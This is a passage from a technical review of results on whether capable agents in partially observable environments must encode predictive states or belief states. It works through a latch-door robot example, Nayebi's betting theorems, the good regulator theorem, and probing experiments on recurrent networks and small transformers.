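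Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026) give general conditions for this kind of recovery in *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*. Under these conditions, a model that fits the data almost as well as the true one must also have nearly the right hidden probabilities, up to the names of the states. For environments with no more hidden states than observations, one condition is that every action has an invertible transition matrix, so that no action turns two different beliefs into the same one. They can relax this to a condition on all the actions together. The restless latch violates the invertibility condition, since every action resets the belief to 0.5. Zhang and colleagues also write that it is unclear whether near-optimal learning requires accurate hidden probabilities.

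Even for the original latch door, the recovery assumes that the latch has two conditions. If each latch also had a colour that affected nothing, the robot would observe the same things. More generally, the 2013 paper points out that one can always add states to a hidden Markov model without changing what it generates.

### Tests and predictive states

A different choice of world model avoids the problem. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) describes a system's state entirely by predictions about future observations. The basic unit is the *test*, a sequence of actions with an observation after each one. The probability of a test after a given history is the chance that those observations follow if the agent takes those actions. For instance, the probability of the test "push, go back, push: inside, outside, inside" is the chance that two pushes in a row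 will work.

A *predictive state* is a list of probabilities for certain tests, called core tests, that is enough to calculate the probability of every other test. In the linear version, each of the other probabilities is a weighted sum of those on the list, with weights that don't depend on the history. Littman and colleagues prove that a linear predictive state never needs more core tests than the smallest POMDP for the same environment has hidden states. They prove this by writing each test's probabilities from every hidden state as a row, then adding tests until any new row is a weighted sum of the earlier ones.

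For the latch door this gives four core tests, as many as there are hidden states. If the calculation may be non-linear, two are enough. "Service: inside" has probability 1 or 0 and shows which side the robot is on. "Go back, push: outside, inside" shows how likely a push from outside is to work. While the robot is outside, the second test's probability is the chance that its next push works. The table gives some values, assuming that the robot goes back outside after every success.

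| Pushes since the last service | Belief in a sound latch | Next push works | Next two pushes both work |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| one failure | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| two failures | 0.059 | 0.235 | 0.075 |
| one success | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| one success and one failure | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.34 |

The robot can keep these predictions up to date without any reference to a latch. Write x for the probability that the next push works. To find its new value after a failure, the robot divides the probability of "fail, then work" by the probability of "fail". The first of these is always 0.16, since 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.8 × 0.2. So the new value is

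- after a failure: 0.16 / (1 − x);
- after a success and a return outside: (x − 0.16) / x.

A failure changes the probability from 0.5 to 0.16/0.5 = 0.32, and a second failure changes it to 0.16/0.68 = 0.235, as in the table. Swapping the names of the two kinds of latch would change the belief column but not the two prediction columns. At the restless doors, the probability that a push works is always 0.5, and the predictive state correctly does not distinguish between them.

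Shaw and colleagues point out that predictive states contain no explicit transition or observation probabilities, so a planner can't use them directly for a new goal about the underlying states. For example, a robot that had only the last two columns of the table could aim to get through the door, but we couldn't tell it to leave the latch in sound condition.

### Bets on observations

Nayebi presented his theorems at the 2026 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. His tests are slightly more general than those of Littman and colleagues. A test fixes a sequence of actions and a *set* of acceptable observation sequences, so "at least five of these 20 pushes work" is a single test. After some history, the agent bets on the test by reporting "yes" or "no" through a separate channel, called a report bit, that doesn't affect the environment. The environment then runs the prescribed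 actions. The agent succeeds if it said "yes" and the test came true, or said "no" and it didn't.

These bets are fair in the sense that "yes" and "no" pay the same, so the best answer is whichever is more likely. By Nayebi's lemma on single choices, the expected loss from picking the less likely answer is small near even odds and grows as the odds move away from even.

His Theorem 2 draws the consequence for an agent whose failure rate, averaged over some distribution of histories and tests, is at most δ̄. Consider only the tests whose probability differs from ½ by at least γ, and let q be the share of such tests in the distribution. On these, the agent's average probability of betting wrongly is at most

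δ̄ (1 + 2γ) / (4γq).

Suppose the robot at the latch door is outside after either one failure or one success, with equal probability, and has to bet on whether its next push will work. The chance is 0.32 in one case and 0.68 in the other, so γ = 0.18 and q = 1. If its average failure rate is 0.01, it bets wrongly at most 1.9% of the time. A robot that always bet "yes" would have an average failure rate of 0.26.

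Theorem 2 doesn't cover tests close to even odds, and it doesn't always require the agent to keep track of anything. Suppose the tests are "at least five of 20 pushes work" and "fewer than five work", with a service before every push. The first comes true with probability 0.994, whatever has happened before, so a robot could get both bets right from a fixed list of answers, without using its history. Nayebi's Theorem 5 separately addresses what an agent has to remember. Theorem 2 does guarantee that the policy encodes the more likely outcome of most of the clear-cut tests. That is one bit for each combination of test and history, much less than a predictive state.

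### Why fair bets hide the odds

Nayebi's Proposition 1 shows that the bits from many fair bets are not, in general, enough to recover the actual probabilities, even if the agent bets perfectly on every possible test.

His proof uses two environments with the same four states. The agent starts in one of two states that look the same, x₀ with probability r and x₁ with probability 1 − r. Whatever it does, it then moves from x₀ to y₀, where it observes 0, or from x₁ to y₁, where it observes 1, and stays there forever. The environments differ only in r. Any two different values between ½ and 1 would do, such as 0.6 and 0.9.

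From the start, the agent sees either an endless row of zeros or an endless row of ones. A test may accept the zeros, the ones, both or neither, so the probability that it accepts is r, 1 − r, 1 or 0, respectively. Since r is above ½ in both environments, the best bet is "yes" if the test accepts the zeros and "no" otherwise. A perfect agent therefore gives the same answers in both environments, even though the probability of seeing a 0 next is 0.6 in one and 0.9 in the other.

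Anyone who ran each of these two environments a hundred times from the beginning could tell them apart, which is not true of the restless doors. The difficulty is that the environment tosses its coin only once and each question reveals only which side of ½ a probability is on. If the agent could return to the start, an experimenter could use the test "at most k of the next N tosses give 0" to estimate r, as in the proof of Theorem 1.

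### Bets against a lottery

Nayebi solves this by having the agent choose between a test and an independent lottery with a known probability λ of winning, instead of betting for or against the test. The agent succeeds if it chose the test and the test comes true, or if it chose the lottery and wins. An optimal agent prefers the test whenever the test's probability is above λ, so its choices at different values of λ narrow down that probability. Nayebi relates his bets to existing work on eliciting probabilities from people.

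The experimenter uses K lotteries with evenly spaced probabilities (k − ½)/K, for k from 1 to K. The estimate of the test's probability is how often the agent prefers the test to each lottery, averaged over the K lotteries. For example, with K = 10 the lotteries have probabilities 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on. After one failure at the latch door, an optimal robot prefers its next push, which succeeds with probability 0.32, to only the first three lotteries, so the estimate is 3/10 = 0.3.

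According to Theorem 3, if the average failure rate over histories, tests and lotteries is at most δ̄, the mean squared error of these estimates is at most

2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

With K = 10 and δ̄ = 0.01, the bound is 0.02 + 0.0025 = 0.0225, and its square root is 0.15. The table gives the square root for other values.

| Lotteries (K) | δ̄ = 0 | δ̄ = 0.001 | δ̄ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.520 |
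| 10 | 0.050 | 0.067 | 0.150 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.142 |

With a single lottery, the odds are even and the bound is useless, as Proposition 1 would suggest. Adding lotteries helps only until the agent's mistakes become the main source of error. At δ̄ = 0.01, going from ten lotteries to a hundred barely improves the bound. An error of 0.15 is small enough to distinguish a push that works 32% of the time from one that works 68%, but not to distinguish one failure from two.

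The error is squared because a smaller misjudgement leads to fewer wrong choices, and each one does less harm. Suppose the robot behaves as if its next push had a 0.42 chance of working instead of 0.32. It then chooses wrongly only when the lottery's chance of winning lies between those two values, which is true of about a tenth of the lotteries. Each of these mistakes lowers its chance of success by 0.05 on average, so the average loss over all lotteries is about 0.005, which is half the square of the error. The proof shows that no other pattern of mistakes can produce the same error with a smaller loss, apart from a small correction for the gaps between lotteries.

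Failure rates are relative, which makes mistakes at low odds look worse. Nayebi's bound does not account for this. For this one push, with many lotteries and an average failure rate of 0.01, the error is at most about 0.09.

Theorem 3 makes very few assumptions about the environment. It doesn't require every state to be reachable from every other, or even the hidden probabilities to stay the same over time, because it treats each history and test separately. Nayebi thinks this makes it suitable for open-ended, real-world settings. However, the experimenter learns only the probabilities that the bets cover. An experimenter who knows that the next push has a 0.32 chance of working still needs a new round of bets to learn what the chance will be after another failure.

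### Recovering the update rule

Theorem 4 recovers the rule that turns old predictions into new ones, so the experimenter can calculate the remaining predictions. A linear predictive state with d core tests has one matrix for each combination of an action and the observation that follows. Multiplying the current list of predictions by this matrix gives, for each core test, the probability that the observation occurs and the test then succeeds. Dividing by the probability of the observation gives the new predictions.

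For a small example, merge the robot's actions at the latch door into two: *try*, which means pushing from outside and going back if the push worked, and *service*. The robot observes whether a try worked, and servicing always gives the observation "did not work". Two core tests are enough, "the next try works" and "the next try fails", with probabilities x and 1 − x. The matrix for a successful try is

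| | weight on x | weight on 1 − x |
|---|---|---|
| works, then works | 0.84 | −0.16 |
| works, then fails | 0.16 | 0.16 |

With x = 0.5, the first row gives 0.42 − 0.08 = 0.34, the chance that two tries in a row work. Littman and colleagues note that the weights in such a rule can be negative, so they are not probabilities.

Nayebi recovers these matrices by using threshold bets to estimate the predictions before and after one more step, and then solving a set of linear equations. He needs more than Theorem 3 does:

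- The environment must have a linear predictive state of finite size. By the theorem of Littman and colleagues, every finite POMDP has one.
- The experimenter must question the agent after d histories that give linearly independent lists of predictions.
- The bound on the average failure rate must hold at these histories, both for the core tests and for every core test preceded by one more action and observation.
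- The mean squared error from Theorem 3, written ε, must be small compared with the differences between the histories. With S for the matrix of their predictions, |A| for the number of actions and |O| for the number of observations, the condition is d√((1 + |A||O|)ε) ≤ 1/(2‖S⁻¹‖).

The last condition is severe even in this small door example. If the two histories are one failure and one success since the last service, ‖S⁻¹‖ is 2.78, and ε must be at most 0.0016. With ten lotteries, even a perfect robot doesn't qualify, because 1/(4K²) is 0.0025. With a hundred, the robot's average failure rate must be at most 0.0008. Even when the condition is met, the guarantee is weak. The theorem bounds the total squared error in the matrices by a constant times ε, and here the constant is about 17,000. Even with a perfect robot, the experimenter would need about 660 lotteries for each test to bring the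 bound below 0.01. The real error would probably be much smaller, because the constant comes from general inequalities about matrices. But Theorem 4 is best read as describing what happens as the failure rate goes to zero. Nayebi expects its conditions to hold only in restricted settings that someone can reset.

If the recovery succeeds, it can reveal hidden probabilities as well as predictions. The eigenvalues of the matrix above, the factors by which it stretches certain vectors, are 0.8 and 0.2, which are the hidden success probabilities without labels. Shaw and colleagues explain, using a result by Carlyle and Paz, that the matrices of a predictive model are those of the hidden process in different coordinates, provided the model has as many core tests as the process has states. A change of coordinates doesn't affect eigenvalues. So if an agent predicts observations well enough at the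 latch door, its policy determines the two numbers that Cifuentes could recover only with goals about the latch itself. At the restless doors, the predictive model has fewer core tests than there are hidden states, and it doesn't contain the hidden numbers.

### How close the premise is to the conclusion

An obvious objection is that Nayebi's tasks already consist of making predictions. The agent answers a question about the future, the environment carries out actions the agent did not choose, and the agent does well if its answer was right. Proving that such an agent must be able to predict seems circular. The agent also doesn't need to be able to act on its environment, so a commentator who never touched the door could pass every test. The theorems would not cover a robot that opened doors skilfully but had no way to report a bet.

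Nayebi answers that the report bit involves no loss of generality, because any agent can commit internally to one of two incompatible plans before acting. He is right that a separate channel is not an unusual requirement, since the first action plays the same role in the diagnostic goals of Theorem 1. With hidden states, however, the first action can disturb the state that the experimenter wants to ask about. If the robot had to signal "yes" by servicing the latch, its bet on the next push would no longer be about the latch as it was before. A signal without side effects, such as lighting one of two lamps beside the door, avoids this.

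His answer doesn't address the prescribed actions. In ordinary tasks, incompatible plans usually involve different actions. As with agents that look one step ahead, the choice between them shows only which plan is better, even if the agent commits to a plan internally.

Some ordinary tasks do contain a bet, though. When the robot at the latch door has the goal of making its next push work and must decide whether to service the latch first, it is in effect choosing between a test with probability x and a lottery with even odds. After one failure, a robot that pushed anyway would have a failure rate of 0.36, so doing this job well requires knowing whether x is above or below 0.5.

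More elaborate goals give finer lotteries. Four pushes, each made right after a service, have 16 equally likely outcomes. The experimenter can list j of them and set the goal of either pushing now and getting in, or servicing now and then getting one of the listed outcomes. The second option succeeds with probability j/16. If an optimal robot, after one failure, pushes when j is 5 or less and services when j is 6 or more, then x is between 0.3125 and 0.375. With eight pushes, the range is 0.004 wide. Both options are actions a robot might take at a door, and they need neither a report bit nor an outside lottery.

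The strength of the objection therefore depends on how broad we assume the agent's competence to be. If an agent is competent at all goals about observations up to some depth, as Richens and colleagues assume for goals about states, then at a door like this one its competence already includes bets that determine its predictions. The conclusion is then no closer to the premise than it is in Theorem 1. If an agent is good only at its job, the theorems apply only to the extent that the job includes such bets. Nayebi accepts this, describing necessity as relative to the tasks and writing that no theorem can force an agent to distinguish internal states that its goals never test.

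### Repeating a history

The comparison above works because servicing the latch gives the robot a fresh start. Goyal and Yadav assume fresh starts more generally, in the form of episodic resets. Their abstract, published by the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes the work as an extension of Theorem 1 to partially observable environments. Its main claim is that if an agent acts optimally on a "sufficiently rich class of goals", predictions of what it will observe are implicit in its policy. The abstract does not define that class, give an error bound for the recovered model or mention suboptimal agents.

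Its central idea is that resets allow the same history to be recreated and probed repeatedly. Theorem 1 needs many trials with the same success probability, but when the state is hidden, each trial changes the history and therefore the next trial's success probability. At the latch door, a push that follows one failure works with probability 0.32, but if it fails, the next one works with probability 0.235. With resets, the robot can start again until a first push fails, then count only the push after that. Each counted push works with probability 0.32, independently of the others. If the robot can meet a goal by getting either at most k or more than k successes in 25 such pushes, an optimal robot switches from aiming for more than k to aiming for at most k at k = 8, which gives an estimate of 8/25 = 0.32.

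The number of resets needed to repeat a history exactly grows exponentially with the history's length. One particular order of five successes and five failures has a probability of 0.16⁵, so the robot would need about 9,500 resets on average to produce it once. Goyal and Yadav report that reaching a belief state *close* to the intended one is enough, and that this adds only a small, bounded error while reducing the number of samples exponentially. The latch door shows why this could work. After five successes and five failures in any order, the belief in a sound latch is 0.5, the same as after a service, so one service can replace thousands of resets. Small errors in the belief also matter little, since an error of 0.05 changes the chance that the next push works by only 0.03.

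This shortcut requires knowing which histories lead to similar beliefs. At the latch door, that means already knowing something about the 0.8 and the 0.2, or having estimates of the predictions themselves. The abstract leaves open where this knowledge would come from. Resets also cannot reveal hidden differences that never affect an observation. At a restless door, the belief is 0.5 both before and after a reset.

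## What an agent must remember when it cannot see the state

An agent must use memory to make up for what its observations leave out. The standard advice is to remember the belief state. For any reward in a POMDP, some optimal policy depends on the history only through the belief, so a robot that knows its belief about the latch can discard the record of its pushes and still act optimally. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, give the usual formulation that the belief is a *sufficient statistic* of the history for acting optimally.

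Beliefs can be sufficient for optimal control without being necessary. A robot at the latch door whose only goal is to be outside can go back at every step and remember nothing. Nayebi describes the classical results as constructive. They show how to build an optimal controller from beliefs but leave open whether a good controller needs them. A proof of necessity has to show that an agent whose memory lacks certain information will fail at some goal.

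### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt dates from 1970, when the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that acts to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) reports that the 1970 paper has over 1,700 citations and that people still dispute what it proves.

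In the paper's mathematics, the regulator sees the state of a system and chooses an output, and the two together determine an outcome. The regulator is good if the outcome has the lowest possible entropy, meaning it is as predictable as possible. Suppose the regulator sometimes produces a common outcome and sometimes a rarer one in the same state. It could lower the entropy by always producing the common one, so an optimal regulator produces a single outcome in each state. Any randomness left in its output doesn't affect the outcome. Without that randomness, the output is a fixed function of the state, and Conant and Ashby call that function a model.

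A constant function is also a fixed function. At the plain door, a robot that always goes back is outside after every step. The outcome is perfectly predictable and no regulator could be simpler, so under the theorem this robot is a model of the door. But it would behave the same way if pushes worked three times in ten or never.

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, John Wentworth makes the same complaint about a regulator that copies the state to its output. He also notes that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the state, so it has nothing to infer. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* (2022) calls the main result correct but trivial. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) defend a different version of the idea, in which an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having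 a model. This result is about how an observer can interpret the agent, so it does not require the agent to remember anything.

### A regulator that does not yet know its task

Wentworth repairs the theorem in two steps. In the first, the regulator receives data about the state instead of the state itself, and it maximises expected utility instead of minimising entropy. If two sets of data lead to the same posterior, called the belief here, they pose the same decision problem, and a regulator without pointless variation responds to both in the same way. Its output therefore depends on the data only through the belief. But this again shows only that the belief is sufficient for choosing the output. The regulator behaves *as if* it computed the belief, but it could be a lookup table.

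The second step makes the regulator store something. It now receives the data, keeps whatever it chooses to keep, and only later learns what its task is. Wentworth lists four conditions:

- the regulator makes optimal decisions, in the sense of expected utility;
- the data arrive before the task, so the regulator has to carry information from one to the other;
- memory is costly, so the regulator stores as little information as it can while remaining optimal;
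- the tasks are varied enough that, for any two sets of data with different posteriors, at least one task has different optimal strategies.

The tasks may depend on the hidden state but not directly on the data. Wentworth also assumes that there is only one optimal strategy. He says the conclusion holds without this assumption, but he does not write out the proof.

Under these conditions, the regulator's memory is the posterior, up to a choice of encoding. If two sets of data give different posteriors, some task requires the regulator to act differently on each, which it can't do if its memory is the same for both. If they give the same posterior, every task has the same solution for both, so a memory that distinguished them would store more than the regulator needs.

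For example, suppose the robot services the latch, makes some pushes, and returns outside. It then learns its task, which is to choose between betting that its next push will get it in and entering a lottery that it wins with probability λ. Two different beliefs about the latch give that push different chances of working. When λ lies between those chances, the robot should push under one belief and enter the lottery under the other. If λ can take any value, the tasks are varied enough for the theorem to apply, so the robot has to remember its belief.

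Each successful push multiplies the odds that the latch is sound by four, and each failure divides them by four. The robot therefore needs to remember only a single whole number, its successes minus its failures since the last service, rather than a probability. Under Wentworth's theorem, this tally counts as a posterior because anyone who knows how the door works can convert between the tally and the probability.

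Both of the last two conditions matter. If λ is always ½, the robot only has to remember whether its successes outnumber its failures, which takes one bit. If its memory doesn't have to be as small as possible, it can keep a complete log of its pushes, which contains much more than the belief. Trained agents are unlikely to be exactly optimal or to have the smallest possible memories, which limits how far the repaired theorem applies to them.

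### What it costs to merge two histories

Nayebi's Theorem 5 does not require the agent to be optimal or its memory to be minimal. The memory can be any function of the agent's history, as long as the agent's bets depend on the history only through that memory. An agent *aliases* two histories if it has the same memory after both.

Suppose a mechanic opens the latch door's cover, lets the robot see the latch, and closes it again. From then on the robot sees only that it is outside. It has to bet on whether its next push will work. The push works with probability 0.8 if the latch was sound and 0.2 if it was worn.

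If the robot's memory merges the two cases, it must bet the same way in both. Suppose it always bets "yes". After seeing a sound latch, it wins with probability 0.8, the best possible, so its failure rate is 0. After seeing a worn latch, it wins with probability 0.2 when the best possible is 0.8, so its failure rate is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. The average failure rate is 0.375. Always betting "no" swaps the two failure rates and gives the same average.

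Tossing a coin does not help either. If the robot bets "yes" with probability q, its failure rate is 0.75(1 − q) in the first case and 0.75q in the second. These add up to 0.75 for every q, so the average is still 0.375, and no robot with this memory can get a lower average.

The general theorem averages over pairs of histories that end in the same observation, and over tests. A test is a *witness* for a pair if it comes true with probability at least ½ + γ after one history and at most ½ − γ after the other. Let a be the probability that a randomly drawn pair is aliased and a randomly drawn test is a witness for it. The agent's average failure rate is then at least

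a × 2γ/(1 + 2γ).

The proof is the calculation above. On a witness, if an agent has merged the pair, its probabilities of betting wrongly on the two members add up to 1, and Nayebi's lemma on single choices gives a minimum loss for each wrong bet. In the mechanic's example, a = 1 and γ = 0.3, so the bound is exactly 0.375. The bound also limits how much an agent can forget. If the average failure rate is 0.01 and γ is still 0.3, then a is at most 0.027.

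The next table gives the lowest average failure rate for a robot that merges two histories at the latch door. For the last column, the robot chooses between its next push and a lottery, at the odds that make the merger most expensive. (Theorem 5 itself covers only the fair bets.)

| Histories merged | Next push works | Fair bet on the next push | Costliest lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw a sound latch / saw a worn latch | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
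| One success / one failure | 0.68 / 0.32 | 0.265 | 0.157 |
| Just serviced / one failure | 0.5 / 0.32 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Saw a sound latch / one success | 0.8 / 0.68 | 0 | 0.039 |
| Three more successes than failures / four more | 0.791 / 0.798 | 0 | 0.002 |

The zeros mean only that this bet does not separate the histories. A longer test can sometimes separate them. If the robot has seen a sound latch, its next three pushes all work with probability 0.512, so it should bet that they will. After a single success, the probability is 0.411, so it should bet that they won't. A robot that merged these histories would have an average failure rate of at least 0.023 on the three-push test.

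Nayebi calls what his theorem requires "belief-like memory". The term is slightly too strong, because a robot that keeps a complete log meets the requirement without having computed any beliefs. The log keeps different histories distinct, so the robot can wait to calculate probabilities until someone asks it to bet. The theorem therefore rules out certain kinds of forgetting but does not restrict how the agent stores what it remembers.

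Two of Nayebi's corollaries need similar caution. The first concerns *regimes*, hidden conditions such as whether a latch is sound or worn. Wherever the regime reverses the correct bet, an agent with a low failure rate must keep track of it. This is Theorem 5 with labels attached to the histories. Nayebi compares regime variables to the moods that steer an animal's behaviour across tasks, but stresses that the similarity is one of function and makes no claim about feelings. The second corollary, on *informational modularity*, divides the tests into blocks and shows that memory must preserve the distinctions each block tests. It does not show that an agent stores them in separate modules, since a memory that mixed them together without losing information would also meet the requirement.

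### When two memories must agree

If two agents are good at the same bets and neither remembers more than it needs, do they remember the same things? Nayebi's Corollary 5 gives conditions under which they do. Sort the tests, for each history, into those where "yes" is right by a margin of at least γ, those where "no" is, and those too close to call. The result is the history's *decision profile*. The corollary makes three assumptions about the two agents:

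- their average failure rates tend to zero on the same pairs and tests;
- neither memory distinguishes histories with the same decision profile;
- whenever two histories have different profiles, the tests include a witness for them.

Each agent's memory then divides the histories exactly as the profiles do, so a translation table can convert either memory into the other even if the agents use different codes.

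The last assumption is stronger than it looks. Suppose the only test is whether the next push works, and γ is 0.1. The profile is "too close" when the robot has just serviced the latch, "yes" after one success and "no" after one failure. One robot could merge "just serviced" with "one success", and another could merge it with "one failure". Both would bet perfectly, because the two bets are equally good just after a service, and neither would remember more than it needs. But no translation table converts either robot's memory into the other's. The corollary excludes this case because no witness separates "just serviced" from the other two.

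Adding more tests doesn't always help. At the latch door, two histories whose beliefs differ by less than 0.2 cannot have a witness with γ = 0.1, because no test's probability changes by more than the belief does. If any test puts two such histories on different sides of a margin, the assumption fails. Closely spaced beliefs are normal in environments with hidden states, so the corollary fits best where a few clearly different situations matter.

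Nayebi offers this result as a formal perspective on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that learning pushes different networks towards a shared statistical model of reality. The agreement he proves is about which histories an agent tells apart, so two networks could agree in this sense and still arrange their internal activity quite differently.

### What an agent may forget

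An agent can safely forget any distinction that none of its goals depend on. Suppose a light near the latch door comes on every tenth step. A robot that had to predict all its observations would need to count the steps, but one that only has to get through the door would not. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) lists tracking such irrelevant information as one drawback of using beliefs.

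*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) classifies memories by what can be computed from them. The least demanding kind determines the value of each action, meaning the reward an agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts optimally. A richer kind determines the expected reward and the probabilities of the memory's own next state. The richest, which corresponds to a belief state, also determines the probabilities of the next observation. A memory of a richer kind also meets the requirements of the less demanding kinds, but not necessarily the reverse. Under this classification, ordinary training of a recurrent agent on reward alone requires only the least demanding kind.

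An agent can act well while remembering even less than it would need to know the values. If the latch robot has one push to get in and may service the latch first, it can choose by knowing only whether its failures outnumber its successes. The value of pushing straight away also depends on the size of the difference.

Differences that hardly affect a choice are nearly as safe to forget. The robot in the last row of the table stops counting when its successes are three ahead, and loses at most 0.002 on any one lottery by doing so. This is risky if the robot has to update its memory as it goes, because after a few failures its count will be wrong, and the difference it forgot may then affect its choice.

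Careless compression can also merge histories that require different actions. *Particle Belief Representations* gives the example of a belief with a single peak and one with two symmetric peaks. The two can have similar averages and spreads, but an agent that is probably in the middle of a room should act differently from one that is at one end but doesn't know which.

### Belief states in recurrent agents

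Finding out whether trained networks hold beliefs requires experiments. Showing that a network contains information about the belief is much easier than showing that it needed that information to succeed.

Lambrechts and colleagues trained five designs of recurrent network to estimate the values of actions. These networks read a history one step at a time and carry a hidden state forward. In one environment, a T-shaped maze, the agent walks down a corridor and must turn towards a treasure at the end. Only its first observation shows which way to turn. During training, the researchers estimated the mutual information, in bits, between the hidden state and the exact belief, and averaged the results over four runs.

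In a corridor of length 50, a perfect record of the belief would contain 6.67 bits, and the best networks reached about 6.5. Networks with more information about the belief tended to earn more reward (a correlation of 0.82), and none with less than 5 bits earned the maximum. The correlation was weaker, between 0.53 and 0.60, in the other environments, which included a longer maze, a maze in which the agent sometimes moved at random, and a mountain walk where it had only a noisy reading of its altitude.

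The task itself does not require all 5 bits. The optimal policy, as Lambrechts and colleagues describe it, goes down the corridor and remembers the first observation, which is one bit. Most of the remaining information is about the agent's position. The networks had a reason to track position because they were learning values, which depend on it. With a discount of 0.98 per step, the treasure is worth about 1.5 at the start of the corridor and 4 at the end. The 5-bit threshold therefore describes what successful networks of this kind contained, and a different way of training might have succeeded with less.

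High mutual information also doesn't show that a network has computed the belief. The belief is a function of the history, so a hidden state that encoded the raw history would score just as well. A second experiment gives better evidence that the networks select what they store. Lambrechts and colleagues added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. During training, the hidden states gained information about the relevant part of the belief and lost information about the irrelevant part, and both trends continued long after the policy had become optimal. But with four irrelevant variables in the maze, the network examined still held more information about them than about the maze, so its memory was far from the minimal memory that Wentworth's theorem and Nayebi's corollary assume.

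### Belief states in small transformers

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, do not have to carry a memory forward in the same way, because they can look back at earlier inputs at every step. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked whether transformers form beliefs anyway in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol in sequences from Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three symbols. The network took no actions and never saw the hidden states.

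A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that Mess3 produces form a fractal pattern there. Shai and colleagues recorded the network's 64 internal activations after every possible input and used linear regression to map them to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the map to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone had not produced the pattern.

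For Mess3, beliefs and next-symbol predictions carry much the same information. They differ more in a second process, which repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. An observer of this process can hold 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. The distances between beliefs inside the network closely matched the true distances (R² = 0.95), but matched the distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network therefore retained distinctions that it did not need for its next prediction. These may matter for later predictions, as they do for the robot that stops counting. For this process, the experimenters could recover the beliefs only by combining the activations of all layers.

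These results show that the beliefs are present in the network, but Shai and colleagues report a counterexample to the claim that they must be encoded linearly. A transformer with weights set by hand solved the second process perfectly without encoding the beliefs linearly, so the task doesn't require the linear encoding that training tends to find. They also did not test whether the network uses the encoded beliefs to make its predictions. For recurrent networks, they cite an older theorem that the best possible prediction requires a hidden state with all the information from the past that bears on the future. They describe the theorem's implications for transformers as much less obvious.

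Later experiments suggest that trained transformers hold something close to the belief. Bayes' rule updates a belief one symbol at a time, whereas a transformer layer combines all the past symbols at once. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) derives an update that fits this restriction. The update starts from the long-run average belief and adds the shift that each past symbol would cause alone, reduced according to the symbol's age. The paper uses this approximation to explain the patterns inside one-layer transformers trained on Mess3.

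*Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) followed 16 Mess3 transformers for 10 million training steps, ten times as long as the 2024 experiment. The error in the decoded beliefs fell smoothly along with the error in the predictions. Farrugia-Roberts then trained one network for 100 million steps, and its belief error eventually rose again and began to level off. Transformers of finite size cannot represent the exact beliefs, so he suggests that the network was converging on a nearby alternative. He claims only a correlation between more accurate beliefs and more accurate predictions.

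In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes with hidden states into one stream of 432 symbols, then trained networks on it with no indication that it combined five processes. A belief over all combinations of hidden states varies in 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only ten. The main network used about ten. It had only 120 dimensions available, too few for the full belief, but a network with 480 gave similar results. Separate beliefs lose no information here because the processes are independent. When the researchers linked the processes so that separate beliefs lost information, the networks still learned the separate beliefs first and added dimensions only gradually, so at first they predicted from less than the full belief state.

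*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the idea to processes that influence one another, and finds that for some of them transformers use even fewer dimensions than the theory allows. As in the other transformer experiments, the networks were small and the experimenters knew the hidden process in advance. The next step, according to the paper, is to discover beliefs in networks where nobody knows the correct ones.

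## Agents with limited computation and memory

None of the necessity theorems makes any assumption about the agent's computation. Richens and colleagues prove Theorem 1 for any agent with a low enough failure rate, whatever its architecture or training, so it covers a lookup table as well as a planner. The theorem therefore also applies to agents with tight computing budgets, and an agent too small to contain the model doesn't meet the regret bound.

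Limited computation may prevent every real agent from meeting the theorem's bound, in which case the theorem is true but doesn't apply to any of them. It may also prevent an experimenter from extracting the world model from an agent that has one.

### How hard it is to be good at everything

Suppose a robot has to leave a building through a corridor with 50 switches and 100 alarms. At the start, one alarm is armed at random. Each alarm is disabled if any one of three particular switches is in the right position. The robot passes each switch once, in order. It sets some of them itself, and the others are set at random while it watches.

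If the robot can see which alarm is armed, it only has to consider three switches; otherwise it needs settings that deal with all 100 alarms at once, and it has to adapt them to random events along the way. The environment has only about 10,000 hidden states, which record the armed alarm, the robot's position and whether the alarm is dead. But for corridors of this kind in general, deciding whether the robot can be certain of escaping is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

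*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), gives the general picture.

| What the agent sees | Difficulty of finding the best policy | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| The full state | P-complete (time grows polynomially with the number of states) | The robot knows which alarm is armed |
| Nothing | NP-complete (believed to need more than polynomial time) | The robot sets every switch and learns nothing on the way |
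| Partial observations | PSPACE-complete (believed harder still) | The robot sees how chance sets some switches |

Even the problem in the first row is harder than it looks. To plan for a goal made of many sequences joined by "or", an agent may have to track its progress on every sequence at once, which can enormously multiply the number of states. A neural network that chooses an action in a fixed number of layers is a fast parallel computation, and such computations probably can't solve P-complete problems.

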